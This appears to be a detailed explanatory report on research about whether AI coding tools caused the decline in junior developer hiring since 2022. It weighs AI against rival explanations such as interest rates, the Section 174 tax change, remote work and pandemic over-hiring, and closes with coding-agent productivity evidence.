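If AI is behind the fall in hiring, losses should be larger where it does the work than where it helps a person do it. To test this, the researchers used Anthropic's data on conversations with Claude. A conversation counts as automation if the person hands over a whole task, or is present throughout but keeps pasting in errors for the model to fix until the task is done. It counts as complementary use if the person refines a draft with the model, asks it to explain something or has it check finished work.

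The researchers then compared occupations on automation use, complementary use and total use together. Among 22-to-25-year-olds, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in automation use. A standard deviation is roughly the gap between an average occupation and one that ranks above five sixths of the rest. The effect was 3.6 points at ages 26 to 30 and less than 1 point from age 41. Complementary use had no clear relationship with young workers' employment but was associated with slightly faster growth for workers over 40. Newer usage data from late 2025 and early 2026 gave similar results.

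Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this their most direct evidence on mechanism, and it is better than exposure scores alone, which don't separate the two kinds of use. But it still compares occupations that differ in many other ways. The data also come from users of a single company's products, and employees handing tasks to Claude does not necessarily mean that employers are hiring fewer people. A cruder comparison points in the same direction. In the states with the most Claude use per worker, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell about 19 percent, and the fall was smallest in the states with the least use.

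The researchers explain why beginners should suffer most by distinguishing two kinds of knowledge. Codified knowledge is what people can write down and teach, such as the syntax of a programming language. Tacit knowledge comes only with practice, such as a sense of which part of an old system will break when someone changes it. Language models learn from text, so they should be better at replacing codified knowledge than tacit knowledge. New graduates have mostly codified knowledge to offer, while experienced workers have both.

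To check this, the researchers had the language model GPT-5.4-mini rate more than 7,500 job titles from 1 to 10 on both codified and tacit knowledge. Employment of 22-to-25-year-olds grew more slowly in occupations that rely heavily on codified knowledge, while employment of older workers grew faster in those that rely heavily on tacit knowledge. The codified result is no longer statistically significant when the researchers control for the share of college graduates in each occupation, so it may mostly reflect a difference between degree-level jobs and others. The tacit result remains significant with the same control.

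The researchers' instructions to the model also listed programming as an example of codified knowledge, and building and construction as an example of tacit knowledge because people learn it through hands-on apprenticeship. The ratings are therefore not independent evidence that trade work is hard to write down. If the hypothesis is right, it supports moving to a trade only for people whose software knowledge is still mostly codified. New apprentices would also lack the tacit knowledge that protects experienced tradespeople.

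### Firms that adopted AI

The payroll data are anonymous, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not tell which firms use AI. Hosseini and Lichtinger, two Harvard economists, identified adopters from job advertisements in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025). They combined the advertisements with LinkedIn résumés of about 65 million workers at more than 280,000 US firms between 2015 and 2025. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised at least one job for someone to bring generative AI into its operations. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so, making up 3.7 percent of the firms and about 16 percent of the jobs.

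Between 2015 and 2022, junior employment followed parallel trends at firms that adopted AI and at other firms. From the first quarter of 2023, it fell at adopters relative to other firms, and the relative decline reached about 9 percent after six quarters. Senior employment had been growing faster at adopters since 2015, and its trend did not change. Most of the junior decline came from slower hiring. Separations of junior workers also fell relative to other firms, though by less than hiring, and promotions rose slightly. By early 2025, junior employment in highly exposed occupations at adopting firms had fallen about 7 percent relative to less exposed occupations.

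In a second test, Hosseini and Lichtinger aligned firms by the date of their first such advertisement. They found no significant difference between adopters and other firms in the eight quarters before that date. Junior employment began to fall about two quarters after the advertisement and was down 8 percent after eight. This makes it harder to argue that adopters were already following a different trend, although a firm's first advertisement is only a rough guide to when it started using AI. The measure also misses firms where employees use AI tools without a formal programme, and counting those firms as non-adopters would probably make the estimated effect too small.

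Their result seems to conflict with experiments that find AI helps novices most, such as one in which AI assistance raised the productivity of customer support staff by about 14 percent on average. Hosseini and Lichtinger reconcile the two with a model of how firms divide up tasks. If AI takes over three of junior developers' ten equal tasks and the juniors do the other seven 25 percent faster, the firm needs 7 ÷ 1.25 = 5.6 tasks' worth of junior time, 44 percent less than before, even though every junior is more productive. Juniors could make up for this by taking over some of the seniors' tasks, but in the job advertisements, exposed tasks disappeared from junior roles at adopting firms and there was little sign of senior tasks moving to juniors. The model holds each firm's output fixed, so it leaves out any growth that cheaper work might bring.

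The decline began within months of ChatGPT's release, which is puzzling because firms usually take years to reorganise around a new technology. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that some firms stopped hiring juniors for work they expected AI to do soon but that it could not yet do, though they cannot test this directly with their data. If they are right and those firms expected too much of AI, the decline could prove partly temporary. A student choosing a career in 2026 would then be reacting as much to employers' forecasts as to what AI can do. However, the gap in the payroll data was still widening in mid-2026, which is some evidence against a quick reversal.

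The résumé study also finds that junior jobs are shrinking through slower hiring while senior jobs are not. It doesn't confirm the 19 percent figure, because it defines junior by job level instead of age and compares firms instead of occupations.

Hosseini and Lichtinger also ranked junior workers' universities by prestige and found the largest relative declines in employment among graduates of middle-tier universities, with smaller declines at the top and bottom.

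### Recent graduates

Unemployment among recent graduates in computer science and computer engineering is about 7.1 percent, according to the Associated Press' *As the coding boom fades, computer science grads focus on AI skills* (2026). That is more than double the 3.3 percent rate for all developers in 2025, though the two rates are not strictly comparable, because only the graduates' rate includes people who have never worked in software. Graduates in philosophy, art history and ethnic studies have higher employment rates.

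AI is not the only reason for the high unemployment rate, part of which the Associated Press attributes to the huge number of students who enrolled in computing during the boom. If the number of graduates grows faster than entry-level jobs, unemployment rises even when employers hire as many people as before. This is a reason to be cautious about entering the field now, whether or not AI caused the problem.

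The rate also shows little about the kind of work the other 93 percent have found. One graduate in the article, Jack Zemke, sent out hundreds of applications before a civil engineering firm hired him to promote the use of AI. He would have counted as employed throughout his year there, although most computer science students have a different sort of employer in mind. He then moved to an AI start-up. Universities say that most of their graduates eventually find jobs, increasingly at smaller businesses that want help with AI.

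The fixed ADP sample covers small employers least, so part of the shortfall it shows may be a move to other firms rather than a loss of jobs. Such a move can still hurt the workers who make it. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) sets out a theory in which beginners learn tacit skills from experts at work. If AI keeps juniors away from the most productive firms and mentors, it can shrink the later supply of the expertise that makes AI useful. Developers who get good early training might then be scarce and well paid in ten years, while those who start at a firm with no experienced developers would find it harder to reach that position.

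## How much of the change AI caused

AI has probably reduced the hiring of junior developers, but it accounts for at most half of the fall in technical hiring since 2022. That estimate comes from a study of companies that bought GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Most other research compares jobs with high and low AI exposure, but differences between them may be due to other things that affected the same jobs, including pandemic over-hiring, higher interest rates, a tax change, remote work and disrupted schooling.

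Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked some of these rival explanations in their payroll study by comparing occupations that are alike in some other respect. To control for college share, for example, they compared exposed and less exposed occupations with similar proportions of graduates. The table gives employment growth for 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations minus growth in the least exposed fifth, from November 2022 to June 2026. The ranges are approximate 95 percent confidence intervals.

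| Control | Gap, percentage points | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of college graduates | −9.1 | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8.0 | −19 to +3 |

Only the college control makes a large difference. A control is no better than the measure behind it, though.

### Pandemic over-hiring

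Technology companies expanded quickly during the pandemic, so part of the later fall could be a return to normal. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, followed 5,414 large companies that employ 38 percent of American programmers. Monthly technical hiring at these companies rose from 2.5 percent of technical staff to 3.0 percent during 2021, then began to fall in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out.

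The payroll records contain a similar boom, in which young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed fifth between 2018–19 and mid-2020. This relative level has since fallen about 30 points, and the first 13 only undid the boom. Economists call this a pre-trend, a difference between two groups that was already developing before the event under study.

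By November 2022 the exposed jobs were back at roughly their 2018–19 position. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that a simple correction would have stopped there, but the decline continued for more than three years. This argument is good but not conclusive. Most people hired in the boom are now over 25 and have left the youngest age band, but many still work for the same employers. A firm that hired 300 graduates in 2021 when it needed 200 might hire fewer for several years, even after its number of 22-to-25-year-olds had returned to normal.

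Over-hiring by technology companies can't be the main cause of the payroll gap, because the gap shrinks only slightly when the researchers leave those companies out. It better explains the fall in software jobs specifically.

### Interest rates

The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, which made it more expensive for companies to borrow and expand. In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) argue that this explains most of what people attribute to AI. Both are economists at Google, which sells AI. They found that job postings in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022 and fell sharply for the rest of the year. About 38 percent of workers in those occupations are in information, finance or professional services, which they consider especially sensitive to the cost of capital. Less than 2 percent of workers in the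 least exposed fifth are in these industries.

They also doubt that companies could have reacted to AI so fast. Almost half of the fall in employment among young developers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023. OpenAI did not launch the business version of ChatGPT until that August, and at the end of 2023 fewer than 10 percent of large American businesses planned to use AI in production within six months.

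The youngest age band shrinks whenever hiring slows, so a general hiring freeze can also look like harm specific to young workers. In an example by Iscenko and Curto Millet, the 22-to-25 band loses a quarter of its members in a year without hiring or layoffs, while the older bands stay the same size. In their data, postings for junior and senior roles in the most exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel.

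Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested the interest-rate explanation with an existing measure of how strongly each occupation responds to rate changes. Occupations with high AI exposure were less sensitive on average, partly because construction is very sensitive to rates and barely exposed to AI. Controlling for rate sensitivity moved the estimate only from −17.9 to −17.8. But the measure uses rate changes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss what happened to software firms in 2022.

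The later timing is better evidence against interest rates as the main cause, because rates stabilised and then fell while the gap for young workers kept widening. Ageing also explains less than Iscenko and Curto Millet's example implies, since the payroll researchers found a similar divergence among 18-to-21-year-olds and in jobs that don't require a degree, where people start work younger. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) responded to the point about the speed of the early fall by saying that the decline starts later after accounting for shocks to whole firms. A later start fits better with the pace at which companies adopt software, but the firm-adjusted estimates became weaker in the August 2026 revision.

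In *You're (not) Hired* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, Tucker tried to measure the effect of interest rates directly. He estimated that employment of 22-to-24-year-olds in the most exposed industries fell 12 percent in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release. Unexpected changes in monetary policy could account for up to a quarter of the relative decline, or about 3 of the 12 points. Those changes did not explain why hiring dropped so abruptly when ChatGPT was released, though Tucker also found some signs of earlier shifts around the start of the pandemic.

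Sweden's central bank raised interest rates in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT's release. Economists there used that gap to separate the effect of higher rates from that of ChatGPT, and they report in ProMarket little evidence that ChatGPT drove the fall in job advertisements. The advertisements cover workers of all ages, so this result doesn't contradict Tucker's finding about young workers.

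Rodgers and Kassens, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, also favour a business-cycle explanation. They describe a "low-hire, low-fire" economy in which companies keep their staff but hire few people, which hurts anyone looking for a first job. But they attribute about a third of the rise in unemployment among 18-to-24-year-olds to growing demand for AI skills, according to Higher Ed Dive. In their account, employers expect more of applicants because of AI, and a young developer can respond by learning the tools.

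### The tax change on software research

Until 2022, American companies could deduct all their research and development spending from taxable profit in the year they spent the money. A change to Section 174 of the tax code then required them to spread the deduction for domestic research over six tax years, with 10 percent in the first, 20 percent in each of the next four and 10 percent in the last. Developers' salaries count as research costs under this rule.

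The Pragmatic Engineer's *Will US companies hire fewer engineers due to Section 174?* gives the example of a company with $1 million in revenue and $1 million in engineers' pay. In 2021 it had no taxable profit. In 2022 it could deduct only $100,000 of that pay, so it owed tax on $900,000 of profit it had not made. At the 21 percent corporate rate, the bill was $189,000, nearly the pay of one engineer earning $200,000.

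The extra tax shrinks over time for a company whose payroll stays the same, because deductions from earlier years add up. In the second year this company could deduct $300,000 and would owe $147,000, and by the sixth year it would owe nothing. A growing company would keep paying more than under the old rule.

*The Consequences of Limiting the Tax Deductibility of R&D* (Cowx, Lester and Nessa, 2025) compares companies whose financial year ended in December 2022, the first to which the rule applied, with companies whose year ended in September, October or November, to which it did not yet apply. Research spending fell by about 4.5 percent at the first group relative to the second, and by 11.6 percent at the most research-intensive companies. The choice of year-end has little to do with AI, so this is good evidence that the tax change reduced research spending. The study did not measure jobs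 and covers only public companies. The Pragmatic Engineer's example suggests that small firms short of cash were at greater risk.

The tax change probably reduced software hiring in 2022 and 2023, but it is a poor explanation for the continuing gap among young workers. A law that took effect in July 2025 restored the immediate deduction for domestic research, including software, according to *A Novel Convolution-Based Stratified Attribute Estimator for QRE Determination* (2026), a paper on research tax credits. The payroll gap kept widening after that. Junior hiring has also fallen in countries where American tax law does not apply.

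### Remote work

Early-career workers' share of new hires is about 8 to 11 percentage points below its 2019 level in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, and the number of entry-level hires is down 14 to 29 percent, depending on the country (Fortune, 2026). The figures come from *The Broken Ladder* by Lambert and Schindler (2026), who think the main cause is remote work. Beginners learn by working near experienced colleagues, and managers find it harder to supervise them remotely, so a company whose staff work from home has more reason to hire people who already know the job.

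Lambert and Schindler used records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job postings from 2017 to 2025. When they considered AI exposure alone, the junior share of hires had fallen about 5 points more by 2025 in occupations that scored two standard deviations higher. Remote-work exposure alone gave a similar result. When they included both measures together, the remote-work effect remained, while the AI effect shrank sharply and was often statistically indistinguishable from zero.

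The measures of AI exposure and ability to work from home are hard to separate because they rank occupations similarly, with a correlation of 0.77. Software developers are near the top of both rankings, and electricians are near the bottom. The result therefore depends heavily on the minority of jobs where the rankings differ, such as bank tellers and receptionists, who have fairly high AI exposure but can't work from home, and therapists, who can work from home but have relatively low exposure.

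In the payroll data, young workers' employment grew more slowly in occupations exposed to AI, even among jobs that people can't do remotely. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could and still found that AI exposure predicted a fall in the junior share of hires. The results may differ because Lambert and Schindler rely mostly on online résumés and define a junior by role, whereas Brynjolfsson and colleagues use employers' records and define a junior by age. Neither group has shown that the other's data are wrong.

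Lambert and Schindler also found that junior hiring later fell more at companies and in regions that had advertised remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022. This makes remote work a credible partial cause, although companies that adopted it may differ in other ways.

Remote work may also have made it easier for companies to use AI for junior work. In Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, David Deming argues that remote work broke junior jobs into separate pieces and put routine office tasks into a form that machines can read. A manager who has learned to send a written specification to a junior at home can send the same specification to a chatbot. If Deming is right, controlling for remote work removes part of AI's effect from the estimate, because remote work helped companies use AI this way.

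The distinction matters to students because companies could fix a problem caused by remote work with better supervision or more days in the office, but those changes won't bring the jobs back if AI is doing the tasks that juniors used to do.

### Weaker schooling

People who were at school or university during the pandemic may have learned less, which would make employers more reluctant to hire new graduates. Occupations exposed to AI employ more graduates than others, so this could look like an effect of AI. Controlling for college education reduces the payroll gap from 17.9 to 9.1 points. In the larger sample of firms with records since 2021, it reduces the gap from 19.3 to 5.9 points, which is not statistically significant.

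College share may stand in for something that hurt young graduates regardless of AI, such as lost schooling, in which case the smaller figure is closer to AI's contribution. Or it may stand in for AI itself, because colleges teach the codified knowledge that language models reproduce best. Controlling for college share would then remove some of AI's effect, and the larger figure would be closer.

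Schooling can't fully explain why AI-exposed occupations lost young workers, because this also happened in exposed occupations where fewer than 30 percent of workers have degrees. But in occupations where more than 70 percent have degrees, young workers' employment fell overall, with only small differences between more and less exposed occupations. Young developers may therefore be struggling largely for the same reasons as other young graduates.

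### National surveys and earlier recessions

The gap in payroll records is much larger than the one in national survey data. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 13.2 points behind the least exposed fifth in the ADP records, but only 2.2 points behind in the American Community Survey, a large annual Census Bureau survey. The survey's margin of error ranges from a gap of 5.5 points to a small advantage for exposed jobs.

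Most of the disagreement between the ADP payroll data and the national survey comes from education, health and public administration. In those industries, the ADP gap was 7.4 points, while in the survey the most exposed jobs grew 24.5 points more than the least exposed. The two sources nearly agree in professional, information and financial services, with gaps of 23.1 and 21.3 points, so the payroll findings are more trustworthy for the industries where most developers work than for the whole economy. The Census Bureau also revised how it weights the 2024 survey, mainly because of new migration estimates. Without weights, the survey's overall gap is 4.7 points.

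Meng and Chen looked for the same pattern in downturns before generative AI. They measured the change in young workers' employment in exposed industries relative to other industries, then subtracted the same measure for workers aged 35 to 44. This method, called a triple difference, is meant to remove trends that affect a whole industry or a whole age group. From 2022 to late 2025 the result was −0.178 on a logarithmic scale, a relative fall of about 16 percent. It was −0.168 during and after the 2001 recession, and −0.193 during and after the 2008–09 recession.

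Young workers in exposed industries therefore do badly in ordinary downturns too. In the two earlier episodes, however, exposed industries also cut older workers, while this time the estimate for older workers is slightly positive, though too imprecise to rule out no change. Total employment has also grown since 2022, so no comparable recession explains the losses. Meng and Chen conclude that the pattern is not unique to AI, but they do not rule out that AI played a part.

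### Why finding no effect settles little

Several studies of the US labour market find no clear link between AI exposure and total employment. Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, asked how large an effect such studies could have missed. They compared the results with a benchmark in which employers cut jobs to match all the hours that AI saves.

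In surveys, Americans spent 4.1 to 6.3 percent of their working hours using generative AI between late 2024 and mid-2026, and reported that it saved them 1.4 to 2.2 percent of their hours. Each hour spent using AI saves about 0.36 of an hour. In an occupation where people spend 10 percent of their time using AI, they would save about 3.6 percent of their hours. If employers cut jobs to match and output did not grow, employment would fall by about 3.6 percent.

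Meng and Chen then re-estimated a comparison by the Budget Lab at Yale, which had found little relationship between AI exposure and employment. For the same occupation, the largest job loss within the margin of error is about 3.9 percent. That is more than the 3.6 percent expected if all the saved time became lost jobs, so the data can't rule out that outcome. They are also consistent with no job losses. A second re-estimate, based on work by Chandar, allowed a loss of up to 4.5 percent, against a benchmark of 3.5 percent.

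This calculation assumes that workers' use of AI rises in proportion to their occupation's observed exposure, and Meng and Chen chose several of its details after seeing the results. But the basic point doesn't depend much on those details. Even if every hour saved had led to job losses, national employment would have fallen by about 2 percent, which would be hard to detect among other changes in the labour market.

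### Companies that adopted AI

A direct test compares companies that use AI with companies that don't. Baird and colleagues used LinkedIn and GitHub data in *Firms' GitHub Copilot adoption and labor market outcomes for software engineers* and found that adopters were 3 to 5 percent more likely to hire a software engineer in a given month. Entry-level hiring drove the difference. The entry-level gain was 6.6 percent, according to Probabl's *How AI coding assistants are reshaping enterprise demand for skills*, an interview with one of the researchers. Hosseini and Lichtinger, who identified adopters from job advertisements, found the opposite for juniors.

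Raymond and Dillon's data show how such comparisons can make AI appear either to reduce or to increase employment. Companies that later adopted Copilot were larger and had hired more in the 2021 boom. Comparing them with non-adopters before and after ChatGPT's release suggests that their technical hiring fell by 10 percent and their technical workforce grew by nearly 7 percent. Both numbers partly reflect the boom, because adopters' hiring started from a higher level and the people they had already hired still worked there.

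Raymond, of MIT, and Dillon, of Microsoft Research, avoided this problem by using the dates of contract reviews. All the companies in their sample already paid GitHub to store and manage their code, and met with GitHub regularly to review their contracts. Companies find it easier to buy a new tool at such a meeting, when their lawyers and security staff are already involved. GitHub had set the dates before it launched Copilot for large companies in January 2023, so whether a company's review fell in February or October had little to do with its hiring plans.

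A year after their review, companies were about 20 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot than companies still waiting for theirs, and their monthly technical hiring was 7.6 percent lower. The date of the review made no difference to whether most companies adopted Copilot. If the whole drop in hiring came from the minority whose decision the review changed, the average drop at those companies must be several times larger. Raymond and Dillon estimate it at 29 percent, or about 39 technical hires a quarter instead of 55.

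The losses fell mainly on beginners who write code:

- Hiring of junior software engineers fell by roughly 40 percent.
- The number of experienced software engineers hired stayed about the same, but new recruits had about 1.3 more years of potential experience.
- Separations did not rise, and total technical employment did not change in the first year.

Two checks support the causal interpretation. Reviews that took place before Copilot existed had no effect on technical hiring, and later reviews had no effect on hiring for non-technical jobs such as accounting. If companies' general budget cycles explained the result, hiring would probably have changed in both cases.

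This is the best evidence so far that AI has reduced employment among young developers, but it is also evidence that other causes were at least as important. Among companies that never adopted Copilot, the monthly hiring rate fell by a third between January 2022 and December 2024, from 2.7 to 1.8 percent. As a rough illustration, a company that used to hire 100 people would hire 67 after that decline, and 48 if Copilot then reduced hiring by another 29 percent. Of the 52 lost hires, 33 would have been lost even without Copilot. Raymond and Dillon attribute at least half of the fall in technical hiring after 2022 to wider economic conditions.

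The study covers large, established companies up to June 2025. People these companies turn away may find work at smaller ones, so the national loss could be smaller than the company-level figures suggest. On the other hand, Copilot mostly completed code and answered questions in that period, and developers have since gained tools that can finish whole tasks.

### Evidence from Europe

In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys of AI use to government employment records and found almost no effect on pay or hours two years after ChatGPT's release. Young workers in jobs exposed to AI fared worse there too, but the Stanford Digital Economy Lab notes that changes at individual firms were unrelated to whether the firm encouraged AI use. This is fairly strong evidence against AI as the main cause in Denmark, but weaker evidence about software, because the study covered many other occupations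 and an employer's encouragement is a loose guide to how much its staff use AI.

According to Lambert and Schindler, Klein Teeselink found that companies in Britain with workforces more exposed to AI cut employment, mainly in junior positions. He measured exposure rather than adoption, so remote work could explain some of his result. Meng and Chen cite French research that found employers hired fewer young workers in highly exposed jobs but also ended fewer of their contracts, as in the American payroll data. They also cite a Swedish study of employers that points to another possible cause. Swedish law gives employers reasons to protect long-serving staff, so young workers can bear most of a cutback whatever caused it.

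### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Company announcements may overstate AI's effect on jobs because executives have reasons to blame layoffs on AI. Investors may see a layoff as a sign of efficiency if the company credits AI, but as a sign of trouble if it says it is short of money. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, examined three prominent cases and concluded that the companies were mostly using AI as an excuse, a practice known as AI washing.

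The payments company Block announced 4,000 layoffs in February 2026, and its founder, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made smaller teams possible. Block had more than tripled its workforce during the pandemic and was under financial pressure. Snap cut about 1,000 jobs in April, and its chief executive gave AI as the main reason. An activist investor had been demanding lower costs, and 150 of the cuts were spread across many kinds of role in the augmented reality division, where AI coding tools would not be expected to save the most work. Journalists linked Intuit's 3,000 job cuts in May to AI, but its chief executive said AI had nothing to do with them.

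Surveys support some of this scepticism. In one, 59 percent of American hiring managers said they emphasise AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it is received better than citing financial problems. In another, of more than 1,000 executives, 21 percent had made large job cuts in anticipation of AI, while only 2 percent had done so because of AI already in use.

Narayanan and Kapoor take the difference between those two figures as a sign that executives believe too much of what they hear about AI. They may be right, but a worker who loses a job because an executive expects AI to do it has lost it because of AI, even if the expectation is wrong.

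In March 2025 New York added a checkbox to the notices that companies must file before mass layoffs, asking whether AI was a reason. By late May 2026 only one company, Nespresso, had ticked it, for 46 of the roughly 25,000 workers covered by the notices, or 0.2 percent. That is probably an underestimate, because companies report their own reasons, and one that tells investors AI caused its layoffs may be less willing to say so on a government form. The notices also leave out small layoffs and decisions not to hire, which is where most researchers find the effect.

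The main evidence on the other side is Hyman and colleagues' California study of unemployment insurance claims. Claims come from people who have lost work, so they don't depend on the reasons employers give for layoffs. But the researchers compare workers by their jobs' exposure to AI, so interest rates or over-hiring could also explain the higher layoff rates in exposed jobs. Those rates are also hard to reconcile with the payroll finding that separations fell.

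### How to tell a causal claim from a correlation

Suppose companies with an AI tool cut graduate hiring from 100 to 80 in a year, while similar companies without it went from 100 to 95. The larger fall may not be due to the tool. If the first group had hired 140 graduates two years earlier and 120 the year after that, its hiring was already falling by 20 a year and would probably have reached 80 anyway. Claims about a tool's effect are therefore more convincing when they include several years of figures from before it arrived, and deserve caution when the figures start at its release.

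It also matters why some companies got the tool and others didn't. If managers chose it because they were planning to cut staff, the plan could have caused both the purchase and the cuts. A causal claim is much more convincing when something unrelated to hiring determined which companies got the tool, such as a lottery, the date of a contract review or the month their financial year ends. Researchers who write "associated with" or "linked to" usually couldn't make that kind of comparison.

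A good study also checks jobs that AI shouldn't affect. If a company's hiring of caretakers fell as much as its hiring of programmers after it bought a coding tool, the company was probably cutting back overall.

Claims that AI has had no effect need the same care. An estimate of zero effect on jobs is strong evidence of little change if the margin of error is 1 percent either way, but if the margin is 20 percent, the estimate is also consistent with AI having eliminated one in five jobs.

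## Whether demand for developers will fall or grow

The number of developers that employers need depends on how much software people want and how much each developer can produce. AI coding tools raise output per developer, so a given amount of software takes fewer people. They also make software cheaper, so people want more of it. Over the past two decades, demand for software has grown faster than output per developer, so the number of developers has risen. That could continue, but if AI becomes able to do the whole job, more demand for software need not mean more demand for developers.

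### How higher productivity can add or remove jobs

Economists measure how strongly buyers respond to price with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one percent. Call it e, and let A be output per developer compared with its earlier level, so that A = 2 means each developer produces twice as much. If the price of software falls in line with its labour cost, then:

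1. The price falls to 1/A of its old level.
2. Buyers want A^e times as much software.
3. Each developer produces A times as much, so employers need A^e ÷ A, or A^(e−1), times as many developers.

The table shows what happens when output per developer doubles.

| Elasticity (e) | Software bought | Developers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 times as much | 0.71 times as many |
| 1 | 2 times as much | the same number |
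| 1.5 | 2.83 times as much | 1.41 times as many |

The formula holds only if wages stay the same, the AI tools cost almost nothing, e is the same at every price, and nothing else changes how much software people want. Developers' pay must also be the whole cost of software, and sellers must pass on the whole saving to buyers.

The result depends heavily on how much of software's price is developers' pay. Suppose pay is 60 percent of the price, and the rest covers things AI doesn't make cheaper, such as servers and marketing. Doubling output per developer then cuts the price by 30 percent instead of 50 percent. With e = 1.5, buyers want 0.7^(−1.5) = 1.71 times as much software, so employers need 1.71 ÷ 2 = 0.85 times as many developers, a 15 percent drop. To keep employment level, e would have to be about 1.9.

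Many developers write software that their employer uses but doesn't sell. For this software, the price is what a project costs, and the quantity is the number of projects that managers think are worth doing. A bank might have 50 such projects today. If AI halves the developer time each one takes, and the lower cost raises the number of worthwhile projects to 120, the bank needs 20 percent more developers. If the number rises only to 80, it needs 20 percent fewer.

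All of this assumes that every piece of software still takes some of a developer's time. Any software that AI makes without a developer creates no developer jobs, however much of it people want. If AI did three quarters of all software work alone, total output would have to quadruple to keep the same number of developers busy. Once AI can do every part of the job for less than a developer's wage, employers have no reason to hire at that wage, whatever the value of e.

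### How much more developers produce with AI

The first trials tested an early version of GitHub Copilot that autocompleted code as a programmer typed. In a 2023 experiment, Sida Peng and colleagues asked 95 freelance programmers to write a simple web server, and those with Copilot finished in about 56 percent less time. Cui and colleagues later combined trials of almost 5,000 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, and found that access to Copilot raised the number of tasks completed by about 26 percent.

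METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, got the opposite result in early 2025. It asked experienced open-source developers to list tasks on their own projects, then allowed AI on a random selection of them. Tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed, with a margin of error from 2 to 39 percent, although the developers believed AI had sped them up.

People still cite that figure, but the tools have changed a great deal since then. METR (2026) ran a second trial from August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, the ten developers who had been in the first trial finished tasks in about 18 percent less time, and the new recruits in about 4 percent less, but both margins of error included no effect.

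METR considers the new figures unreliable and probably too low, because many developers no longer want to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of participants said they had kept some tasks out of the trial. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse.

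*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) provides the best recent evidence, using GitHub records of what more than 100,000 developers produced. It compares each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week a year earlier, because many developers who seem not to use AI today may be using it privately. The table shows output after a developer had adopted autocomplete, then agents that edit code alongside the developer, then agents that work alone on an assigned task.

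| Measure | Output compared with before AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 times |

Developers may adopt a tool just as a busy project starts, which could exaggerate its apparent effect. Demirer and colleagues reduced this problem by matching people on their previous 12 weeks of activity, and they ran the same test on coding tools without AI as a check. Releases also vary in size, so 1.3 is a rough guide to the rise in finished output.

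They explain the shrinking gain by the human work that remains, such as reviewing code and preparing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows. This measures how easily one input can replace another, and a value near zero means hardly at all. In a simplified version with one stage, where code (C) and human review (H) count equally and both start at 1,

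output = (0.5 × C^(−3) + 0.5 × H^(−3))^(−1/3)

Doubling the code without adding any review raises output by 21 percent, and even unlimited code raises it by only 26 percent. Further gains would have to come from faster review or from AI that takes over some of the reviewing.

If each developer finishes 1.3 times as much software, the basic formula gives a 12 percent fall in jobs with e = 0.5 and a 14 percent rise with e = 1.5. Both changes are much smaller than one might expect from the 17-fold rise in lines of code or from claims about the share of a company's code that AI writes. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2019 review of studies in which developers spent 9 to 61 percent of their time coding. If that time fell to zero and everything else took as long as before, output per developer would rise by 10 to 156 percent.

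### What coding agents can do in late 2026

A coding agent can take a written request, read an existing codebase, write the changes, run tests and fix its own errors. Agents often finish tasks that would take a skilled developer a day or more. They do best when a computer can check the result. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes AIs succeeding at very large software engineering tasks that are easy to check and don't need many new ideas.

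METR measures this progress by how long a person would take to do the tasks that AI can complete. That length had been doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that rate, AI would go from eight-hour tasks to 64-hour tasks in a year. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds longer and more open-ended tasks.

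Models did worse on the tasks that need judgment. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One reason is that AI developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and gets a reward for success. This works well for code that either passes its tests or doesn't, but it is harder to apply to choosing a research direction or, presumably, a product to build.

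New models still speed people up. In a pilot experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR gave researchers eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster and randomly assigned them one of two Anthropic models. The group with the newer model, Fable 5, took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. The speedup over working without AI is probably larger, since both groups used AI. But the experiment covered a single task with a measurable goal, the kind that suits AI best.

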